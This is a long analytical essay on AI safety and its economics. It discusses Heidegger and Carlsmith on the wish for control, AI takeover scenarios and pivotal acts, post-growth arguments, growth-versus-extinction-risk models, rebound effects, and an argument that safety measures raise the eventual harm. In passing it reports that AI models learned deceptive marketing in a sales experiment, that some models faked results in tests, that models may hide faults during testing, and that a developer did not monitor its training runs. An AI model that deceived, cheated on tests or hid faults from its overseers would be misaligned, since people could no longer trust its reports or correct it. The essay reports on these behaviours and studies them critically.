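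A strict follower of Heidegger would call this just a better inventory, since values in several columns are still "orderable as a system of information", Heidegger's phrase for what modern physics requires of nature. That seems too harsh, because accepting that some values don't trade off leaves something that nobody optimises. The negotiators may still split 60 to 40 over the father, as the raters did, but they would have to give each other reasons, and the losers would at least know that they had lost.

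### A gardener for the whole universe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the wish for control as an insider in AI safety who takes the danger of AI takeover very seriously. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, and in an October 2024 Stanford lecture on it, he reconstructs a line of thought that he finds in Bostrom and above all in Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk.

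The argument for controlling AI begins with distrust. Nature is indifferent to people, so they can't count on things going well without intervention. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because a chess program that gets better still only plays chess. Competition rewards power rather than goodness. Most possible arrangements of the world would be worthless, so somebody with good values has to arrange it. And small differences in values may have enormous effects when somebody extremely powerful acts on them. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Nobody else's values match a person's own exactly, so if the argument gives her reason to fear an AI, it also gives her reason to fear what her best friend or her mother would do with the same power.

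Scott Alexander, who described the contests he calls Moloch, takes this line of thought to its conclusion when he hopes for "a Gardener over the entire universe". Yudkowsky thinks someone may have to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he doesn't advocate that. Carlsmith observes that the people in this story have come to resemble the AI they fear, because both want to rule the universe for the sake of their own values. The people's only remaining objection to the AI is that it has the wrong values.

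Carlsmith thereby explains how the wish for control could help to cause a disaster, which Heidegger's essay doesn't do. People who believe that anyone else's success would be fatal have a strong motive to build the most powerful system first and keep control of it afterwards. A similar fear helped to create the atomic bomb, and a physicist who acted on it later couldn't influence how the bomb was used. Leo Szilard helped to start the American project because he feared, reasonably in 1939, that Germany would get a bomb first. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and he was petitioning President Truman to demonstrate the bomb's power without killing anyone and to use it on Japan only as a last resort. As Thomson recounts, the military classified the petition, and Truman probably never saw it.

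Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the distrust is mistaken, because a belief can be true even if it tempts people to do frightening things. He tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who wanted to be gentle with grizzly bears and was living among them when one ate him. Smallpox was natural too, and people were right to wipe it out. Carlsmith wants control within limits, and he looks for those limits in the customs people have developed for living with others who disagree with them. If a man spends his weekends on a pointless hobby in his back yard, his neighbours may not rearrange the yard, but they may stop him from torturing someone there. Carlsmith also sees something worth keeping in humility towards nature, which he calls "green".

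These customs are a better guide for people who build AI than for the AI itself. A fence protects a back yard partly because police enforce the boundary. A system much stronger than the police would respect the fence only if it had learned to care about such boundaries, and developers would still have to solve the alignment problem to teach it that.

A developer could also aim for limited control. Its rules could put human control ahead of capability, requiring a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This would be more like a fence around the bear than a gardener for the universe. Accepting unfinished tasks would even go against the optimization imperative. But these rules wouldn't settle which humans are in control, and a model that reliably obeys its owner is reassuring only if somebody can stop the owner.

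### What an attitude cannot do

No change of attitude will make a misaligned system safe. A more relaxed view of technology won't help a developer find faults that a model has learned to hide during testing. Carlsmith warned his Stanford audience, many of them computer scientists, that the problem is mostly technical and that philosophy can distract people from it.

In Messkirch, Heidegger said that once the danger of a third world war had gone, a far greater danger would arrive, because people might then accept calculation as the only way of thinking. This ranking is hard to defend even on his own terms. He holds that human beings are special because the world reveals itself to them, and an extinction would leave nobody for it to reveal itself to. People who survived but accepted only calculation could still change their minds.

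Heidegger also gives very little advice. He writes that "human activity can never directly counter this danger" and places a tentative hope in art. In *The Question Concerning Technê*, Andrew Feenberg asks why Heidegger doesn't suggest going back to the Greek way of making things if it was so good, and finds Heidegger's essay incomplete without an answer. Thomson replies that Heidegger never meant to excuse anyone from fixing the problems they can fix, which is a fair answer to the charge of passivity. He also replies that the demand for immediately useful answers comes from the same drive that causes the trouble. This second reply is too convenient, because it would protect any philosophy from the complaint that it is useless.

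Heidegger made a serious mistake in treating very different kinds of control as the same. In 1949, in the lecture he later reworked into *The Question Concerning Technology*, he said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He cut the comparison before publication but kept the remark about farming. A theory that can't distinguish mechanised farming from mass murder is a poor guide to which kinds of control people should fear.

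The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes control from domination, a distinction Heidegger missed. In Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, with nobody to hold him to account. A surgeon has almost complete control over an unconscious patient but does not dominate her, because she agreed to the operation and can sue if it goes wrong. The same is true of an inspector who can halt the training of a dangerous model but answers to a court. A company would dominate everyone, however, if its perfectly aligned AI allowed it to ignore courts and voters.

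Accountable control has also worked better than Heidegger expected. In 1955 he said that no commission of statesmen or scientists could brake or direct the course of history in the atomic age. Eight years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Thomson himself credits generations of activists with real progress in controlling nuclear arms, work that a suspicion of control would have discouraged.

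### If Heidegger is partly right

A laboratory that accepted the sounder parts of this criticism would keep its tests and monitoring but change how it handles disagreement among raters. For the question about the father, it could ask raters to write down their reasons, and reward an answer only if both those who put safety first and those who put his wishes first thought it treated their concern fairly. Ordinary scores would be enough for translations and other work where raters agree about what they are judging.

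The laboratory would also consider who ends up in control if a safety plan succeeds. Some plans require one company or government to gain a decisive lead and then use it well. The laboratory should count that as a serious danger in its own right, however sincere the people involved are. The danger doesn't always rule a plan out, because a reckless rival may be close to building the same system. But a plan that leaves the winner answerable to somebody is better than one that relies on the winner's good character.

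Heidegger's most useful idea is the ability to let a device go, which engineers can treat as a practical requirement. Most schemes for controlling AI ultimately depend on someone switching a system off. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system read all its scans, and after five years its radiologists have retired or lost the skill. If the system starts to behave strangely, the managers can still switch it off, but some patients would then die because they weren't diagnosed, so the managers will probably look for reasons to leave it on. A hospital whose doctors read scans unaided one day a week could switch the system off at once. Regulators could require such practice, as they require airline pilots to rehearse engine failures. It would slow the hospital's work and add to its salary bill, so a competitor that skipped it would look more efficient until it had to switch off its own system.

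## Does an economy built on growth make AI more dangerous?

Post-growth economists think that in an economy that depends on growth, most precautions put the organisations that take them at a competitive disadvantage, AI companies included. A hospital that pays to keep its doctors in practice while a rival saves the money would be one example. O'Neill and colleagues give three reasons why post-growth scholars reject GDP growth as a goal in rich countries. Economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

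The tie to energy and materials is the most disputed of these. Britain has roughly halved the greenhouse gases it emits at home since 1990, while its economy has grown by well over half. In a 2023 study that also counted emissions from making imported goods, Jefim Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, and Jason Hickel found eleven rich countries that had cut their emissions while growing. At the rates they found, cutting emissions by 95% would take more than 220 years on average. So economies can grow while their emissions fall, but emissions haven't yet fallen fast enough to meet climate targets.

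AI could make this dispute more urgent. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which currently equals about one six-thousandth of the sunlight the earth absorbs. If energy use grew by 2% a year, this heat would equal the absorbed sunlight in about 440 years. At 10% a year, a rate that some economists think AI could bring about, it would take about 90 years. The earth would become uninhabitable well before then, so an economy growing at 10% a year would soon have to grow almost entirely without using more energy.

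None of this makes an AI system harder to control. To show that growth does, the post-growth argument has to link growth to what AI companies build.

### A company with no owners

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, offers one in the form of a thought experiment. He supposes that engineers have solved the technical side of alignment, so a superintelligent AI reliably pursues the goals it has. The economy is a neoliberal one, in which governments mainly support markets and otherwise leave them alone. A company in this economy grows largely by reinvesting its retained earnings:

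retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − depreciation − taxes

Companies that retain more grow faster and come to make up more of the economy, even if nobody plans it. Pueyo then considers what very advanced technology would do to each part of the formula. AI would replace workers, including senior managers. Some people may keep their jobs because machines need scarce minerals and human bodies don't, but their wages would fall to what they need to survive and work.

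Investors do no better, because a company that has no owners, or belongs only to other companies, can reinvest what its rivals pay out in dividends. Pueyo compares people who live off such companies to parasites, which in nature survive a high death rate only by reproducing very fast. Governments end up bargaining with companies over taxes. Eventually the companies sell mainly to one another, and the economy keeps growing with people either absent or working for no purpose.

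Bostrom argued that even a tiny share of an astronomically large GDP would make everyone rich. Pueyo replies that such a share might buy very little if food still needed land and energy that companies wanted for other uses. He sees some hope that rich investors might support degrowth out of self-interest if they understood that AI would replace them too.

The step about owners is doubtful. A charitable foundation has owned most of Bosch, the German engineering company, since the 1960s, and Bosch reinvests nearly all its profits. Bosch is large, but it hasn't driven out competitors that pay dividends. Shareholders can also vote, and they would presumably object to being phased out. Pueyo avoids much of this objection by assuming that politics hardly constrains the market. He doubts that milder reforms would work, partly because the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in 2015 that nobody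 knew how to write rules for AI. The European Union passed a long set of AI rules in 2024, though it is too early to say how well they work.

Pueyo is more convincing when he says that solving alignment would not determine which goals AI systems end up serving. If competition selects the goals, even the people who own the systems may not get what they want. Kulveit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion seven years later in their work on gradual disempowerment.

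### Five problems and some remedies

O'Neill and colleagues divide what they call the economic alignment problem into five parts. AI capabilities are growing exponentially, which people find hard to foresee. Developers face few constraints, and some of their supporters, known as effective accelerationists, want markets to advance AI as fast as possible. Explosive growth could outweigh any efficiency gains and wreck the environment. Owners could use AI to replace workers and become much richer.

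The last part is the loss of meaning and purpose. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that, by 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be ones people disliked. By 2023 estimates, this pattern had weakened or even reversed, and AI threatened satisfying jobs such as teaching and therapy.

They overstate the first part. The length of task that AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months, and they infer from this that models will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. But a builder who can work unsupervised for ten days isn't ten times as capable as one who can do so for only a day. AI has also improved very quickly by other measures, so their argument doesn't depend on the 1,000-fold figure.

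Their remedies include caps on the energy or computing that AI may use, and taxes on environmental damage. Caps are practical because an inspector can measure a data centre's electricity use far more easily than a model's aims. But a cap doesn't determine how the computing is used. A company that runs short may cut its safety tests before its service to paying customers, so a regulator would have to reserve some computing for safety.

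O'Neill and colleagues also propose governing AI as a commons, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Many of the commons she studied were fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users could keep outsiders out, which is impossible with a model that anyone can download. A commons for dangerous AI systems would therefore have to restrict access to the models while sharing decisions about them.

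The same roadmap calls for citizens' assemblies. Ireland's assembly on abortion spent five months on the question, and the referendum came a year after that. That pace would be reasonable for deciding who should own AI, but much too slow for deciding whether to release a particular model.

Another proposal is to turn the main AI laboratories into non-profits, or to replace them with an international body like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, because donations couldn't pay for the computing it wanted. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. A non-profit that relies on investors for its computers has less power than its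 charter suggests, so the proposal would need a great deal of public money.

### Would AI learn to pursue growth?

O'Neill and colleagues' strongest claim is that developers in a growth economy would be training AI to pursue growth itself. This claim still needs a mechanism, since RLHF doesn't supply one. Language models are trained on a great deal of text praising economic growth, but also on the degrowth literature, and a model can learn about a goal without adopting it.

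A more plausible route is training that rewards commercial success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. This is worrying. The models learned to mislead customers in order to sell things, but there is no sign that they acquired growth as an aim of their own.

An economy without growth could produce the same kind of fault. A public health service might train a model to shorten its waiting lists and get one that discourages sick people from joining them. The fault comes from rewarding a measure that only roughly matches what people want, and public bodies use many such measures. The strong claim therefore gives alignment researchers little reason to change their plans, except when they are training a system directly on profit.

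### What revenue does to caution

The weaker claim is that competition for revenue makes developers less careful. Anthropic is a good test because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and set up a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

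At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing fast or keeps persuading investors that it will. A pause of several years could bankrupt the company, and that risk can affect its managers' decisions even if they aren't greedy.

Yet eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Four days later, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's figures, so investors had hardly panicked. But the delay was also small, and the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by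 only two or three days.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) offers some evidence of carelessness. It reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR, an evaluation group, began testing. OpenAI has since started to monitor runs of its most capable models. Either commercial haste or an ordinary oversight could explain the gap.

Competition can also reward caution. Customers don't want an AI agent that fakes its results, so a developer that prevents this should sell more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs, while one of Google's models did so in more than 60%. Companies in the same market evidently have some choice about how well their systems behave. Competition rewards caution less when the harm falls on people who aren't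 customers, or when a fault stays hidden until long after the sale.

So the weaker claim holds, within limits. A company in Anthropic's position can spend weeks and perhaps months on extra caution, but the contracts it has signed make it very hard to spend years. If safety might require years, somebody has to change the company's contracts, its owners, or the rules for every company at once.

### States without shareholders

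Governments can be reckless without any profit motive. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then greatly expanded its secret programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, reportedly because workers hadn't replaced a filter, and at least 66 people died. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion from 2019, one participant pointed out that fear of conquest can lead a country to build dangerous technology no matter how rich it is.

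A post-growth economist could answer that states also compete for growth, since a larger economy pays for a larger army. But this makes the problem harder, because a country that gave up growth while its rivals did not would expect to become weaker than them. An international laboratory would solve this problem only after the rivals agreed to build it.

Still, the profit motive matters even if states would race without it. Private investors supply most of the money for advanced AI. A contest among a few government laboratories would probably move more slowly, and a treaty would need fewer parties. Taking profit out of AI would be a partial remedy, but it could make things worse if it handed the technology to an unaccountable government.

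### How faster growth could be safer

Some economists have concluded that growth can reduce the risk of extinction, which most degrowth supporters would reject. The main paper is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whom O'Neill and colleagues quote in their case against leaving superintelligence to a startup. The paper starts with the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year. If *X* is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, the probability that civilisation never suffers such a catastrophe is exp(−*X*).

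Suppose people can engineer plagues but can't yet stop them, and this adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If this dangerous period lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 2.5%. If technology stops advancing halfway through, the risk stays at 0.1% a year forever and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

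This only helps if a safer period lies ahead. To find out when one does, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let society give up some consumption for safety. The hazard rate becomes

*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *k* is a constant, *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest goes on protection, or is lost because governments ban dangerous methods. A higher *α* means that technology adds danger faster, and a higher *β* means that sacrifices remove more of it.

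With *β* larger than both *α* and 1, long-term survival depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. Each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing when *γ* is 1, and half as much as the previous doubling when *γ* is 2. If *γ* is above 1, people eventually become rich enough to prefer safety to more goods, so the hazard rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Growth then lowers the total risk. If *γ* is 1 or less, society never gives up enough goods for safety, and the chance of lasting survival is zero.

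In their worked example, *α* is 1, *β* is 2, *γ* is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is 0.1% today and still rising, and the chance of lasting survival is about 65%. If technology leapt forward ten years overnight, civilisation would skip ten years of hazard, which would have added up to 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011. That would multiply the chance of survival by e^0.011, raising it to about 65.7%.

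The same numbers imply a future that few accelerationists would want. Technology would eventually allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but society would hold growth to 0.8% for safety. Even then, the hazard would take about 170 years to halve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulation, because growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

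### When speed itself is the danger

The result is less clear when the danger comes from inventing things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this case by multiplying the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to a power, *ζ*. Without a safety policy, going faster reduces the total risk if *ζ* is below 1, makes no difference if it is exactly 1, and increases the risk if it is above 1. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, the threshold rises to 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), or 5 when *β* is 2 and *γ* is 1.5.

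But this higher threshold assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as testing sewage for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't work this way, because every laboratory needs its own. Much of AI safety is like the equipment, since each new model needs its own tests.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast when *ζ* is above 1.

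Suppose the first AI that outperforms people at everything carries a one-time risk of catastrophe, and all other dangers add up to 0.1% a year. Waiting ten years would then lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. If researchers used that time to cut the one-time risk from 10% to 5%, waiting would be much safer, but if they cut it only to 9.5%, it would be safer not to wait. Any argument for speed or delay therefore needs an estimate of how quickly safety research would progress in the meantime, which no growth model provides.

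### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for higher living standards. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% risk of extinction each year. Jones made up the 1% as an illustration. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. On these assumptions, people should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk.

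If *γ* is 1, the multiple rises so slowly that they should continue for 40 years. They would face a one in three chance of extinction and, if they survived, end up 55 times richer. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the target falls to 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should not use the AI at all.

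Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For someone with a *γ* of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth little more than rapid growth, but longer lives are worth a lot because they directly offset the risk of death. The high figures in the middle column need some caution because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree.

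If extra income does little for people who already have enough, as post-growth thinkers claim, then *γ* is high. In Jones's model, a high *γ* favors caution in rich countries unless AI also saves many lives. More risk is justified in the model for people in poor countries because they have more to gain from growth, though they would face the same extinction.

The evidence on income is mixed. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2013 that reported life satisfaction keeps rising by about the same amount with each doubling of income, which suggests a *γ* of 1. But answers on a ten-point scale are a rough guide to what people would risk their lives for, and many macroeconomists use values of *γ* above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's defence of growth depends on a mild form of the post-growth claim, because without it people never become rich enough to choose safety.

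In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much it is worth spending to reduce its existential risk. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works, which Jones has to guess. Even giving no weight to future generations, he finds that most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP every year, and the average is above 8%. For the United States, 1% would be about $300 billion a year, far more than anyone now spends on AI safety.

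### Standing still on a cliff

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of the danger of stopping by comparing humanity to a climber without ropes on a cliff, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. A society that stopped advancing today would keep nuclear and biological weapons and never develop better defences against them. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) notes that MacAskill expects stagnation because new ideas are getting harder to find and birth rates fall as countries grow richer.

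*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects to the word "stagnation". It argues that a steady-state economy keeps changing without getting bigger. Such an economy might develop better vaccines while using less steel, so technology could keep advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this. Their argument is about speeding up all technologies together, and they grant that promoting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens might do more good. But a government with a shrinking tax base would have to fund vaccines by spending less on something else.

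AI undermines assumptions on both sides of this dispute. If AI can do research, a shortage of scientists or a low birth rate no longer makes global stagnation inevitable, so MacAskill has less reason to fear it. Post-growth economists can no longer count on growth in rich countries to keep slowing by itself.

Pueyo's scenario is most damaging to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, which assumes that people get richer as technology advances and that someone acting for them controls safety policy throughout. In Pueyo's economy, technology advances while wages fall to subsistence. Most people would never become rich enough to put safety first, and they would have no power to insist on it if they did. Faster growth would then bring new dangers without the strict regulation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect to follow. Post-growth economists want to share out the income from AI for the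 sake of equality, but sharing it might also be necessary for growth to make anyone safer.

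## Can making AI safer raise the total harm?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth, whatever people give up for safety lowers the risk of catastrophe. Critics of technical solutions doubt that this always holds, because a safety measure also changes what people do. A system that fails less often attracts more users, who trust it with more important work. Its developer may also feel able to build a more powerful one. Either response could increase the total harm even if the safety measure works as promised.

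### Coal and the rebound effect

Economists have long studied how greater efficiency can increase use, mostly in connection with energy. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons rejected the hope that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer, calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024). Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 as demand for the cheaper iron grew.

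The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that people lose because greater efficiency leads to greater use:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a driver buys a more efficient car and expects to save 100 litres of fuel a year. Each mile now costs her less, so she drives more and saves only 80 litres, a rebound of 20%. If she burned more fuel than before, the rebound would exceed 100%. Economists call this backfire, and it is what Jevons described.

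The size of the rebound depends on how strongly people respond to a lower cost. If a 1% fall in the cost of driving makes people drive 0.2% more, the rebound is about 20%. Backfire would require an increase of more than 1%. Most studies of cars and home heating in rich countries find rebounds of 10% to 30%, but these studies leave out the energy used when people spend the money they save on other things, such as flights. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed estimates for whole economies in 2021 and concluded that rebound might cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. So efficiency usually saves some energy, but much less than engineers expect.

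### How much energy AI uses

AI looks more like Jevons's coal, where greater efficiency led to greater total use, than like home heating. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini models had fallen 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours, or about what a microwave oven uses in a second. But *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though the company had improved its efficiency and bought more renewable power.

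The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and expected this to reach about 945 by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that, but Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year. If both trends continue, the electricity needed to run newly sold chips will grow about 1.8-fold a year.

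Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford conclude in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) that better technical efficiency cannot guarantee less environmental harm. But a rising total doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that the workload of data centres in general rose by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20% to 70%. To calculate the rebound, an economist would have to know how much work the data centres would have done if efficiency had not improved. Some of the growth would have happened anyway because people wanted to stream films, and many of them now use chatbots because the answers have got better.

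*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, developers would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider use. This is plausible because a model can keep working on a hard problem for hours, whereas people stop turning up the heating once their home is warm enough. A cap on energy use would limit total consumption however large the rebound was.

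### From energy to failures

The same reasoning applies to safety if failures take the place of energy:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × harm per failure

An AI system that fills in tax returns might handle a million returns a year and make a serious mistake in 2% of them, at an average cost of $500 per mistake. That is 20,000 mistakes and $10 million of harm. The developer then cuts the failure rate to 0.5%. The improvement attracts more users, and the next year six million people use the system. It now makes 30,000 mistakes, which cost $15 million. Each user's risk of a serious mistake has fallen to a quarter of what it was, but the total harm has risen by half.

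The break-even point is four million users, because the failure rate fell by a factor of four. If people also bring the system more complicated returns, so that the average mistake costs $1,000, the break-even point drops to two million. In general, total harm rises when the number of uses times the harm per failure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

But the five million new customers had to file tax returns before, too. If they did so by hand and made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, that added another 50,000 mistakes a year. In that case, the total fell from 70,000 before the improvement to 30,000 after it, even though the AI system now makes more mistakes than it used to.

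*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on the use of machines to evaluate work, warns against treating Jevons's observation as a law, because the size of a rebound depends partly on substitution and on where the analyst draws the boundaries of the activity. In the tax example, harm rises if we count only AI failures but falls if we count all bad tax returns. Greater use of AI does the most damage when AI does something nobody did before or replaces people who did the job better.

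The paper also predicts a rebound that could help, in which machine evaluation becomes cheap enough that organisations evaluate many things they never used to check. A developer whose safety tests cost a hundredth as much might run a thousand times as many. But the paper adds that routine evaluation could become abundant while evaluation for high-stakes decisions stays scarce, and those decisions matter most in AI safety.

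For ordinary failures, the benefits of greater use can make up for some extra harm, as they did for Victorians who could afford an iron bedstead. But suppose AI agents carry out ten million sensitive tasks a year, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a global disaster, so the annual risk is about 1%. If engineers make each task four times safer and the number of tasks rises to 60 million, the annual risk rises to about 1.5%. No amount of convenience is likely to justify that increase.

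### Do people drive worse with seat belts?

People may also respond to protection by being less careful, which researchers call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in 1975. American regulators had begun in the 1960s to require seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that gave way in a crash. Engineering studies implied that these devices would cut deaths by about a fifth. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that the actual rate up to 1972 was much the same. Car occupants had become less likely to die in a given accident, but there were more accidents and more pedestrians died. He inferred that drivers had offset the added protection by driving more aggressively.

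Later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat-belt use across American states and found that higher use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. Anti-lock brakes are a better example of compensation. In a Munich study from the 1980s, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns and followed other cars more closely than drivers without them, and had about as many accidents.

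In 2000, the safety researcher James Hedlund argued that people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it and gain something by compensating. A taxi driver feels anti-lock brakes working on wet streets and can use them to save time, but he doesn't notice that his steering column is designed to collapse in a crash.

Annual deaths on American roads have fallen since 1966, but not by a wide margin. Between 1966 and 2023, the death rate per mile fell by 77% while the number of miles driven rose about 3.5-fold, so annual deaths went from about 51,000 to about 41,000. Most of the extra driving came from a larger and richer population, and little of it came from people feeling that cars had become safe. But if driving had risen fivefold, annual deaths at the 2023 rate would have been higher than in 1966.

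A more reliable AI agent, like better brakes and unlike a safer steering column, can lead people to take less care, because they notice when it stops making mistakes and save time if they stop checking its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding tool let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so at least some of them were still supervising it, but in a different way.

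A safeguard that users don't notice probably won't make them much less careful. A filter that blocks requests for help with anthrax, for example, gives honest users no reason to be careless, and hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of it. Training that makes a model dependable at office work is much more likely to increase use. RLHF, which helped chatbots spread, is the obvious historical example.

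### The climber who is bound to fall

Greater skill can also lead people into more danger. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, and probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up harder climbs.

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) had already used a similar picture to argue against AI safety. They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from eventually falling. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, and a fall from much higher would kill her, so it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

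Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: sooner or later, AI will fail badly. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
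4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that nobody should provide safety measures for AI. The argument doesn't require anyone to know exactly how bad a failure would be, only that failures are worse on average when the AI is more powerful. It also doesn't apply to safety measures in general, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help it become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle, and invite anyone who finds it repugnant to decide which premise is false. If the argument holds, they think it could support bans on some AI research or restrictions on hardware.

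Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait for the next disaster gives AI time to become more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they doubt that it can. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety also gets harder to achieve because it requires ever greater precision, while causing damage does not. Even if AI helps with safety, protection may fall behind for a while, and such a lapse becomes more dangerous as AI grows more powerful.

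These are good reasons to think failure is hard to rule out, but they don't show that it is certain. If the risk is 1% this year and halves every year, the chance that the failure ever happens is below 2%. Airlines depend on fallible pilots and mechanics, and fewer than one flight in a million now ends in a fatal crash. But airlines became this safe by learning from many crashes, none of which threatened humanity. The point about precision is also weaker for the worst outcomes. A powerful machine acting at random might well kill 10,000 people, but taking over the world would require careful planning, and a machine can make mistakes in that too.

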